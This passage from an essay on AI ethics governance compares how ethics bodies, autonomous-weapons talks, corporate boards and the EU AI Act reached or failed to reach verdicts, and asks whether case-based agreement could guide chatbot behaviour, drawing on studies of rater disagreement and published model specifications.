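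Later reviewers found much the same principles but more differences among the groups using them. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021) summarizes a study by Schiff, Borenstein, Biddle and Laas, who scored 112 documents from 25 countries for 25 ethical concepts. Nonprofits covered the widest range of concerns. Governments gave more attention to economic growth and jobs, and companies to their customers and technical fixes. Nicholas Kluge Corrêa and colleagues compared 200 documents in a 2023 paper and again found that transparency, safety, fairness, privacy and accountability were the most common principles.

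### Red lines in the European guidelines

In 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 experts to write ethics guidelines for AI. The guidelines they published in April 2019 set out four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, which means roughly that people can find out how a system reaches its decisions.

Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher in the group, had worked on a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out. They included lethal autonomous weapons and state scoring of citizens. When the guidelines came out, he wrote in the Berlin newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* that the chairman had asked him to drop the word "non-negotiable", and that industry representatives had then insisted on removing the phrase "red lines". The published text listed "critical concerns" instead, and Metzinger called the result "ethics washing".

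This is one participant's account, though anyone can check the wording of the final text. In June 2019, the same group did agree to propose a ban on the mass scoring of individuals, in a second report with policy recommendations. Perhaps the members found it easier to recommend a ban to legislators than to announce one themselves, or perhaps the criticism had an effect.

### The talks on autonomous weapons

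A lethal autonomous weapon can select and attack a target without human intervention. Since 2014, governments have discussed such weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular weapons such as landmines. In 2019 the treaty's members adopted eleven guiding principles, printed in full in Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin's *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*. The governments affirmed, for example, that the laws of war apply fully to these weapons and that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use them. They affirmed the principles "without prejudice to the result of future discussions".

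Governments conceded nothing by agreeing to some of the principles. Richard Moyes, writing for Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons, said in *Critical Commentary on the "Guiding Principles"* (2019) that the principle on the laws of war "adds nothing", because no government had argued otherwise. He saw more value in the principle on responsibility, since people on several sides of the debate had slipped into talking as if machines could have legal duties.

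The governments disagreed on how much a human must do. Most spoke of "human control", but the United States preferred "human judgment" and insisted on removing "human control" as a stand-alone phrase from the expert group's 2019 report.

An officer might send a drone to patrol a stretch of front line for six hours and attack whatever its software classifies as a tank. An American official could say that the officer exercised appropriate human judgment by choosing the area, the hours and the type of target. Austria, Brazil and Mexico argued in 2019 that ethics requires direct human agency in decisions to use force, and their diplomats could answer that nobody decided to attack this particular tank. Both sides could cite the principle on human responsibility. If the drone targeted soldiers instead of tanks, more governments might object. The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that watches over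 the laws of war, wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly.

In 2021 the expert group on lethal autonomous weapons could not agree on any conclusions, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Its options ranged from a binding treaty to no new law. In 2023 governments asked the group to draft by consensus the "elements of an instrument", without deciding what kind. The group's December draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combined "judgement", the word the Americans preferred, with "control", the word other countries preferred.

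On September 4, 2026, the group adopted its final report by consensus, and this time it included a description of the weapons. Earlier drafts described a "functionally integrated" combination of weapons and other components, which the final version changed to a combination "operating together". The chairman said that this meant the same thing. Aurel Sari doubted it in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). For example, a military weather station may send data to a missile battery that could fire without it. The station was clearly not part of the weapon under the old wording, but it might be under the new one.

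According to a UN transcript, Turkey's delegate also said that the references to control and human judgment set no new legal standard and did not require constant human control. This interpretation was a bit like a minority statement, except that Turkey had joined the consensus.

The CCW's review conference in November 2026 had to decide what to do with the text. The campaign Stop Killer Robots published its midweek count in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the CCW's 128 member countries decide by consensus, so any of them can block a proposal.

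Magnus Løvold, who works for an advocacy group that wants a treaty, followed the last night's bargaining. According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, the majority first gave up its demand for a binding protocol. At about two in the morning, under the draft, governments would still negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both the word "negotiate" and the prohibitions. By half past three, the draft used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer included the prohibitions.

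The governments therefore agreed to work on a text for two more years, until 2028. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) explains that the eventual rules could be binding or optional. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, quotes the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador had chaired the conference, calling the agreement a significant step forward. Campaigners called it the lowest common denominator. After twelve years of talks, the members have not banned or expressly allowed any type of autonomous weapon.

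### Axon's ethics board

Some AI ethics bodies did have to judge particular uses of AI. In 2018 Axon, the American company that makes Tasers and police body cameras, set up an AI ethics board of outside experts to advise on its products. In 2019 the board concluded that Axon should not put face recognition on its cameras, because the technology was not reliable enough and worked less well on some races than on others. Axon agreed to hold off.

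The main reason was factual, and better software could remove it, much as safer methods could have removed the shared reason for the 1997 verdict on cloning a child. In December 2025 Axon began testing face recognition on body cameras with the police in Edmonton, Canada, and described the trial as research.

The board was less united on drones. Axon wanted to test a Taser-armed drone that police would use only where they might otherwise fire a gun. In spring 2022 the members voted 8 to 4 against a limited pilot. Weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, the company announced it would develop Taser drones for schools. Nine members resigned, and Axon paused the project.

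Nine members left, but only eight had voted against the pilot, so at least one of the nine had not. Members who disagreed about the police drone could agree that the company should not have announced a far more ambitious plan over the board's objections. The board had handled its disagreement with a non-binding vote.

### Meta's Oversight Board

The Oversight Board reviews decisions by Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, to remove posts or leave them up. Some of the posts contain AI-generated images. The board's members come from many countries and include former judges, journalists and a former prime minister. Meta funds the board through a trust. Meta must carry out the board's verdict on a post unless that would break the law, but it can reject the board's advice on general rules as long as it responds publicly.

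A panel of five Oversight Board members drafts each decision, and a majority of the whole board must approve it. Members who disagree can have their view included in the published text, without their names. In 2021, the board reviewed Facebook's removal of a Dutch user's video of a child meeting Zwarte Piet, a traditional holiday character whom people play in blackface. Most members upheld the removal because of the harm that such caricatures do to Black people. A minority saw too little evidence linking this video to harm.

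The members started from a shared test taken from international human rights law. A restriction on speech has to follow a clear rule, serve a legitimate aim, and be necessary and proportionate. In the Dutch case, they disagreed mostly about whether the restriction was necessary and proportionate.

The board can also avoid deciding. In May 2021 it upheld Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump after the attack on the US Capitol, but objected that the company had set no end date and had no rule for such a penalty. It gave Facebook six months to choose a penalty, much as the National Commission had sent the drug studies on pregnant women to a national review body.

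### Banned practices in the EU AI Act

Legislators produced the clearest list of verdicts. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, bans eight practices, including social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment, building face databases by scraping pictures from the internet without a specific target, and using AI to infer workers' or students' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The bans have applied since February 2025, and a company that breaks one can be fined up to 35 million euros or 7 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

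The hardest question was whether police could use live face recognition in public places. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to ban it completely, while national governments wanted exceptions, and they compromised on a ban with narrow exceptions. If an eight-year-old girl goes missing, police can search for her face on the cameras at a railway station, normally after a court or an independent authority has approved it. They cannot search for pickpockets this way, because the exception for suspects covers only a list of serious crimes.

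Each country also decides whether to allow the exceptions, so legislators who disliked them could leave the argument to their national parliaments. The Act does not apply to military or national security uses, so it does not cover the lethal weapons on Metzinger's list, although it does ban social scoring.

### Why some bodies reached verdicts

The six examples differ in several ways that might explain their results.

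| Body | Did members have to judge particular uses? | Who set it up | Membership | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writers of the 84 guidelines | Rarely | Companies, governments and others | Mostly rich countries | Shared headings |
| European expert group | No | European Commission | European | Four principles, later a few proposed bans |
| CCW talks | No | Governments | 128 countries | Principles and a description |
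| Axon's board | Yes | Axon | Mostly American | Verdicts, one of them 8 to 4 |
| Oversight Board | Yes | Facebook, now Meta | Global | Verdicts, some with minority views |
| EU legislators | Yes, once the Commission proposed bans | EU treaties | 27 countries | Eight bans, with exceptions |

A duty to decide fits every row, but partly for a trivial reason, since a body whose job is to judge posts will judge posts. The duty didn't make members agree, but it brought their disagreements into the open, where they had to settle them somehow. The Axon and Oversight Board members voted, and the EU legislators bargained.

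The voting rule probably matters as much. If all 98 countries in the campaigners' count belong to the CCW, they make up more than three quarters of its members. A majority that size would have carried any vote on the National Commission. But the CCW's consensus rule gave a few military powers a veto, so the text could contain only what they would accept.

Sponsors' interests affect whether a body reaches verdicts less than one might expect, since Axon's and Meta's boards both ruled against the companies that set them up. They have more effect on which questions a body gets and what happens to its answers. Industry had seats in the European group and, by Metzinger's account, used them to influence its work. Axon went ahead without its board's support. In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking program in the United States, and the Oversight Board later criticized it for announcing the changes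 hastily.

Bodies with global membership can also reach verdicts. The Oversight Board's members come from all over the world, and the CCW's members banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, also by consensus. That ban covered one weapon that few armies depended on, while governments that already use AI to find targets have much more to lose.

The lack of a shared practice is harder to judge. The Oversight Board began without one but has since published many decisions, and under its charter, members are to treat these as precedents. This suggests that a shared practice can come from deciding cases as well as help people decide them. But the members already had human rights law in common. Diplomats arguing over "control" and "judgment" could not rely on law in the same way, because they disagreed about whether existing law was enough.

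### Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine

The philosopher Brent Mittelstadt offered the best-known explanation of why principles might work in medicine and fail in AI. The European group's four principles closely resemble those of Beauchamp and Childress, and Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argued that the resemblance was misleading, because AI developers lack four things that doctors have:

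1. a common aim, the patient's health, and a legal duty to put the patient's interests first;
2. a long professional history, with standards that doctors have revised after their failures;
3. proven ways to turn principles into practice, such as ethics committees and precedents;
4. penalties, such as losing a license.

He thought that without these, each developer would interpret "fairness" to suit itself. He also argued that even a universally accepted principle does not justify the detailed rules people derive from it, so each step from principle to practice needs its own defense. Agreement on principles therefore gives very little support to any verdict. He also cited research suggesting that a code of ethics has no detectable effect on unethical behavior unless an organization enforces it.

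He considered the objection that hospitals worry about money too. He replied that strict regulation keeps them from putting money ahead of patients, while AI companies owe their main duty to shareholders.

"Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI" (Mittelstadt, 2019) lists four things that medicine has and AI lacks: a common aim, a long professional history, proven methods for putting principles into practice, and legal and professional accountability. The National Commission's history supports only part of this argument. The commissioners agreed on most of their rules for research, even though the common aim is missing when a study is not meant to benefit its subjects. Medicine's long history also did not protect the men at Tuskegee. But after 1974, review boards and the threat of losing federal money gave research the methods and accountability that AI mostly lacked in 2019.

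On that reading, governments can supply much of what Mittelstadt found missing, and some writers want to supply the first item as well. According to *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023), fiduciary duties, the legal duties of loyalty that bind doctors and lawyers, are a tested way to align an agent's aims with those of the person it serves. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) applies the idea to conversational AI. The idea suits an assistant with one user but is less useful for the software that screens drivers, because the employer is the customer and the software's mistakes harm the applicants.

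Mittelstadt wrote that if AI ethics led to a regulatory framework with clear duties to users, the principled approach "could be deemed successful". The EU's bans meet that standard for a few practices. For most other uses, the developer or its customer still chooses what "fair" means. Mittelstadt also wanted developers to open real systems to case studies to build up precedents. The Oversight Board does something like this for posts, but Axon's board published only a few reports before most of its members left.

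## Can agreement on cases extend to open-ended AI behavior?

The Oversight Board mostly answers one kind of question, whether a post should stay up. A general chatbot gets requests for resignation letters, school essays, medical advice and help with family quarrels, and the company that runs it has to decide how it should respond to all of them. If people with rival moral theories can agree on cases, as the National Commission's members often did, perhaps they can settle how AI systems should behave without settling which theory is true. That argument needs four premises:

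1. People with rival theories agree on enough verdicts about what an AI system should do.
2. They describe the cases in the same way.
3. The agreed verdicts cover enough of the field, or someone else can decide the rest.
4. A body that writes norms for AI can work under conditions like the Commission's.

### Agreement on particular replies

OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. In 2025 it showed about 1,000 people in 19 countries prompts that reasonable people might want answered differently, and asked them to rank four replies to each. It also had an AI model rank the replies by applying the Spec. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80 percent of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

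The 80 percent figure measures how well people agreed with the Spec, not with one another. OpenAI also warned that the ranking model had learned from human preference data, which probably affected how it applied the Spec.

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) published about 15,000 criteria describing what the same participants wanted from replies to 986 prompts. Some of the criteria conflict. When a user asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one participant wanted no religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another wanted relevant Islamic context. The researchers also made a shorter list of up to four compatible criteria for each prompt, but tensions remain. For a parent who wants to talk to a child about "our beliefs on being gay", the list includes using a neutral tone without personal opinions and also affirming that same-sex relationships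 are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones, which a parent whose religion teaches otherwise would not find neutral.

The researchers then tested the criteria on new replies. People preferred the reply that better fit the criteria a little over 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Many of these replies were rewrites of one another, so some choices were close to ties.

People agree less when they must choose between values. For *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance*, Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues (2026) gave 1,649 American adults ten scenarios, each with two possible responses that favored different values. In one, a user with little saved and no other job has had a bad day at work and wants the AI to write a resignation letter, effective immediately. The AI can either discuss the user's savings and health insurance first or simply write the letter.

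The largest majority in any of the ten scenarios was 74 percent. On a panel of eleven, that would be a vote of about 8 to 3. Two people picked at random would agree about 62 percent of the time (0.74² + 0.26²), and less often in the other nine scenarios. No more than a third of the participants ranked any one value first. About one time in five, people reversed their choice when they saw the same pair of responses in the opposite order, which suggests they had no settled view.

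These scenarios probably understate how well people could agree, because participants could not change the options. A commissioner could have proposed writing the letter at once and adding two sentences about health insurance, and most of the others might have accepted that. The National Commission's members often amended proposals this way.

*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) is a little more encouraging. In that study, 550 people picked the better of two actions, with ten people judging each scenario, and different demographic groups favored particular traits at similar rates. But most of the participants lived in the United States or Britain, and two groups can have the same average while the people within each disagree.

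### Agreement on verdicts and on reasons

Toulmin's account calls for comparing agreement on cases with agreement on reasons, but few researchers have done so. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues had five annotators judge 500 short moral cases, with three annotators for each case. Pairs of annotators gave the same verdict 88 percent of the time, but they agreed much less about which of ten principles, such as avoiding harm or keeping promises, explained a verdict.

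In one case, someone who is supposed to pay cash at a toll booth gives the excuse "No because I stole this car." All three annotators rejected the excuse. Two said it was irrelevant to the duty to pay, and the third chose a different explanation.

The researchers scored agreement on principles by dividing the number that both annotators chose by the number that either chose. The average was 0.42 for everyday wrongs and 0.27 for excuses. If one person picks harm and respect and another picks harm and honesty, they score only a third, though they share a main reason. Two people who guessed would agree about half the time on a verdict with two options, but much less often on a choice among ten principles. So the study fits Toulmin's report, but the gap between 88 percent and 0.42 exaggerates how much more the annotators agreed on verdicts than on principles. The annotators shared a Central European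 background, the researchers had picked cases with clear wording, and the cases concerned what people do, not AI systems.

People can agree on how a chatbot should discuss a subject without agreeing about the subject itself. Meaning Alignment's *OpenAI x DFT* describes a project that asked 500 Americans what values a chatbot should use when someone wants advice about abortion. Republicans and Democrats came to agree on the values, although they still disagreed about abortion, as the Commission's members had.

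Agreement on general principles is easier to get than agreement on cases and may mean less. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), most people agree that AI should be helpful and respect autonomy, but some may never have thought about it seriously. Forcing people to choose between principles would show whether their agreement predicts their verdicts. The resignation letter is such a test, since hardly anyone opposes helpfulness or autonomy, yet people disagree about the letter.

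Even people working from the same written principles can disagree. In *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026), raters judged which of two replies better followed a set of principles, or whether they were about equal. A rater matched the most common answer among the other raters 73 percent of the time on medical examples, but only 52 percent on financial ones.

Unstated reasons become a problem when people try to extend a verdict to new cases. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who writes, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" A short reply apologizes for not speaking "whatever language that is", and a longer one asks what the two words mean. The annotator preferred the longer reply. This looks like a preference for thoroughness, but the annotator wrote that the short reply sounded snarky and dismissive. Someone who did prefer thoroughness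 would have given the same verdict, but the two would disagree when comparing a short, kind reply with a long, condescending one.

### Do people see the same case?

In the resignation scenario, people who think the user is in a crisis will want the AI to slow things down, while those who think the user is an adult acting on months of thought will want it to write the letter. Both groups may still agree on how to treat each kind of user. The scenario doesn't include enough detail to tell which description is true, and in a real conversation the AI might not find out.

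Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, when they had three AI models judge whether replies complied with OpenAI's Model Spec. The judges' agreement was moderate (kappa = 0.42). In one case, a parent wanted a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the reply covered the rest of the subject accurately. One judge found no false statements in the reply, but another rated it inaccurate because it left out two well-established theories.

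In another case, a user wanted a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust rewritten in Gen Z slang and emojis. If judges describe the account as family property that the user may adapt, the request raises no problem, but if they describe it as testimony, it seems to need protection from its owner. The judges here were AI models, but people could easily describe the account in the same two ways.

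In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), five AI judges applied 56 rules to a set of scenarios. For 20 of the rules, they failed to reach consensus in more than half of the scenarios. They disagreed less when they had instructions on how to interpret the rules. A commission could write such instructions, though its members would first have to agree on them.

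The Commission's members could visit a prison and correct their assumptions about it, but a panel judging chatbot replies usually has only the text and doesn't know who wrote it or what happened next.

### A secret between two clear cases

Suppose three 15-year-olds each tell a chatbot a secret and ask it not to tell anyone. Ben has failed a math test. Maya has started hurting herself when she is upset, and says she does not want to die. Leo took a bottle of pills an hour ago. Almost everyone would want the chatbot to keep Ben's secret. They would also want it to urge Leo to call an ambulance, and the company to send help if it can. Maya's case is somewhere between Ben's and Leo's.

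| Circumstance | Ben | Maya | Leo |
|---|---|---|---|
| What could happen if nobody finds out | A bad grade | Injury, perhaps worse over time | Death |
| Whether it can wait a day | Yes | Probably | No |
| What could go wrong if the company tells a parent | He is embarrassed | She stops confiding in anyone, or the parent reacts badly | Little by comparison |

A panel could probably agree on part of Maya's case. The chatbot should not promise secrecy that the company may not keep. It should ask whether she is safe now and encourage her to tell an adult she trusts. The hard question is what to do if she refuses, including whether the company should alert a parent.

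A member who thinks of the chatbot as a diary will say no, since people expect a diary to stay private, but one who thinks of it as a school counselor may say yes. A counselor, though, knows Maya, can see her again tomorrow, and may know that she is afraid of her father, while the company may not know that she is 15.

Experts disagree about such conversations too. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, by Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), three psychiatrists trained together for 90 minutes and then rated 360 AI replies to mental health messages. Their inter-rater reliability ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, depending on what they were rating, and anything below 0.40 counts as poor. Replies about suicide and self-harm were among the most disputed.

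In interviews, each psychiatrist explained their ratings consistently. One began by asking whether a reply could hurt someone. Another worried that a safe but cold reply would make a person close the chat and not try again. The third stressed cultural context and wanted the chatbot to state that it was an AI and not a professional. Of the 170 replies that the first psychiatrist rated 4 out of 5 for being clear about their limits, the third rated 163 a 2.

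If Maya got a polite reply with a helpline number, the first psychiatrist might pass it, the second might find it too cold, and the third would mark it down for not saying that it came from an AI. But one reply could satisfy all three if it were warm, asked about her safety and admitted its limits. The psychiatrists rated replies separately and never had to write one together, so their scores show how much they disagreed at the start, but not whether discussion would have reduced the disagreement.

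Narrower questions also help. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians rated chatbots on points such as whether they had confirmed that a user was in danger, and the reliability of their ratings was about 0.77. The two studies used different rating scales, so the comparison is rough. But clinicians who disagree about whether a reply to Maya was good could still agree that the chatbot did not ask whether she was safe.

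The panel could also vary the case. If Maya says her father beats her, alerting him is clearly wrong. If she says she plans to kill herself on Saturday, her case is much closer to Leo's. Ten or twenty such variations could narrow the range of disputed cases considerably, but the panel would still have to decide Maya's original case.

### A hundred recommendations and a billion users

The Commission made about a hundred recommendations in four years, all within a few areas of medicine and research. More than a billion people use AI systems. If each sent one message a day, and one message in a million raised a question that no settled case covered, that would make a thousand new questions a day.

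Zhang and colleagues tested how well a detailed document handles that variety. They randomly drew 150,000 of the roughly 5.5 million possible pairs from a list of 3,307 values, such as "diplomatic cooperation". AI models then wrote requests in which the two values in a pair conflicted. Removing near-duplicates left more than 300,000 requests, and twelve leading models gave widely differing replies to more than 70,000 of them.

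The AI judges found that all five OpenAI models tested complied with the Spec in 76 percent of a random sample of the scenarios, and in 18 percent of those where the five disagreed strongly with one another. Some of the failures came from the Spec itself. For example, it tells models to assume that users have good intentions, and also to withhold dangerous information. If a request could serve either a researcher or a poisoner, any reply may break one of the two rules.

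The scenarios were deliberately harder than ordinary requests, so 70,000 does not estimate how often real conversations cause trouble. All five models passed three quarters of these hard cases, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes that written norms can cover most cases. But the judges were AI models that often disagreed, and passing did not always mean much. For example, all the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun from household items for self-defense. The judges found every refusal compliant, though only some of the replies suggested another way to stay safe.

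Worked examples can fill some gaps, if people agree on what they illustrate. In one example in the Spec, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model is supposed to write it without moral objections. When a user wanted an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, every OpenAI model refused. Zhang and colleagues thought the tobacco example showed that the models should have written it. One could answer that the business plan can be entirely truthful, while the essay would have to mislead its readers. A casuist would want the list to include both examples and explain how they differ.

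There is some direct evidence that settled cases help people judge new ones. In *Case Law Grounding*, Chen and Zhang (2023) recruited 95 people from three Reddit communities and two demographic groups to decide whether to remove comments or how toxic a post was. Some worked from written guidelines. Others saw similar past cases and marked the ones that applied, and the marked cases determined the decision. In four of the five groups, people using past cases matched their group's own judgments 16 to 23 percentage points more often than people using guidelines. They did better only when the past cases were binding, not when they could look at the cases and then decide for themselves.

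This supports the third premise for simple verdicts, such as "keep" or "remove", in a community that already has a shared practice. It is weaker evidence for Maya's case, which does not arise within a single community.

Referring hard cases to someone else helps a chatbot less than it helped the Commission, because the chatbot has to respond to Maya now, and even a refusal is a response. The company could send some conversations to human reviewers, but at a thousand a day the reviewers would need their own rules for deciding what counts as serious.

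Companies can also leave a question to the user. Someone who wants the resignation letter without a lecture could choose that setting once. Mitic and colleagues calculated that, if each user found the system that suited them best, two AI systems, one putting honesty first and one putting autonomy first, would fit participants' priorities better on average than all 23 models they studied. None of those models put autonomy or helpfulness first. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) supports the complaint about narrow choice. It found that the preferences of 15,000 people in five countries varied much more than the replies of 21 leading models.

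User choice works for the resignation letter because the user bears most of the consequences. It does not work for another prompt in the OpenAI study, in which a manager who thinks women are too emotional for leadership wants to avoid hiring them without getting sued. It also does not settle Maya's case, because part of the disagreement is over whether a 15-year-old should choose the setting.

### Who writes the norms now

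OpenAI published the first draft of its Model Spec in May 2024 (*Introducing the Model Spec*, 2024). *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the document as a mixture of background values and explicit rules, with a process for changing individual parts. The company also keeps a set of test cases, and in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* it promised to add examples from real use. This is fairly close to casuistry, because people can object to a particular example and the company can revise it.

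Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, relies more on reasons. Most of its *Claude's Constitution* (2026) explains what Claude should weigh in reaching "more holistic judgments". The document also names a few things Claude should never do, and gives reasons for those too, because Anthropic hopes Claude will agree with them.

Explained reasons can cover cases nobody has thought of, which a list of verdicts alone cannot do, but they are harder to agree on. A Catholic and a utilitarian might both approve a particular reply to Maya and then object to different paragraphs of the explanation. A company can publish its own reasons without the agreement of people with rival theories. A commission would need that agreement, and the Belmont Report suggests that the reasons it published would be short and rather vague.

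Neither document came from a body much like the Commission, whose members worked on the wording themselves. In OpenAI's survey, participants judged replies separately, without discussion. Researchers and an AI model turned the participants' rankings into proposed changes, and company reviewers adopted some, put off others and rejected the rest. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not gone back to ask participants whether the proposals matched what they meant.

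In *Case Repositories* (2023), K. J. Kevin Feng and colleagues, with a grant from OpenAI, proposed that domain experts, members of the public and language models together build a stock of precedents for AI behavior, for use alongside written principles. For *PolicyPad* (2025), Feng, Cheong and colleagues built an editor in which a group drafts a policy together. Each member can privately test how a model behaves under the draft, then bring the results into the discussion. The Commission had no such tool and had to wait years to see how review boards would interpret "minor increase over minimal risk".

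*Public Constitutional AI* (2024) asks who should develop such "AI case law". Nobody has given that job to a mixed panel with what the Commission had: a full-time staff, a few years, and a legal requirement that someone answer its recommendations. Governments could do so, so the fourth premise is possible, though not yet true. It would be harder to do for AI systems that people use in nearly every country, because no single legislature could appoint a panel that all those countries would trust.

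### For and against relying on cases

Common-law judges have long extended agreement from case to case without sharing a theory, which is probably the best argument that the method can extend to open-ended AI behavior. In *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), the legal researcher Caputo compares AI models to judges and links case-based methods to Sunstein's incompletely theorized agreements. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024) adds, following Sunstein, that announcing general principles risks stamping out differing views, while agreeing on particular cases lets people keep them. If most requests are uncontroversial and the disputes cluster in a few areas, a panel could concentrate on those areas and, like a court, would not have to foresee every case. It could publish its decisions with the dissents and correct its mistakes as new cases come in.

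Caputo also thinks the existing versions rely heavily on experts, which makes them less pluralistic than they could be. The psychiatrists' ratings suggest a further problem, that a company could get a different verdict by hiring a different expert.

Courts, though, have features that a panel on AI would lack. The parties in a lawsuit argue about how to describe the facts, a higher court can settle conflicts between lower ones, and losers usually accept the result because the state enforces it. Maya cannot argue whether a chatbot is more like a diary or a counselor, and she may never learn that anyone decided the question.

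A verdict on a chatbot's reply is also a policy for everyone who sends a similar message. Helping one person write a persuasive letter about a local election seems harmless, but helping ten million people do it in the same week might change the election. OpenAI's reviewers held back some changes partly because participants had judged each conversation by itself, without considering large-scale manipulation. The Commission's members also wrote policies, but a review board would still look at each study before it began.

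In four years, only a few cases, such as the drug that crosses the placenta, split Commission members who had until then agreed for different reasons. A widely used chatbot would meet such cases every day, so a panel that relied on unexamined agreement would have to keep reopening questions it thought it had settled.

These objections are much weaker against a panel with a narrower job, such as deciding what chatbots should do when minors disclose that they are in danger. Its members would include child psychiatrists, parents and people who had once been in Maya's position. They could read real conversations, with the families' permission, and find out what happened afterwards. They would still disagree about some cases, and perhaps about whether to alert Maya's parents, but they would be arguing about the same few facts.
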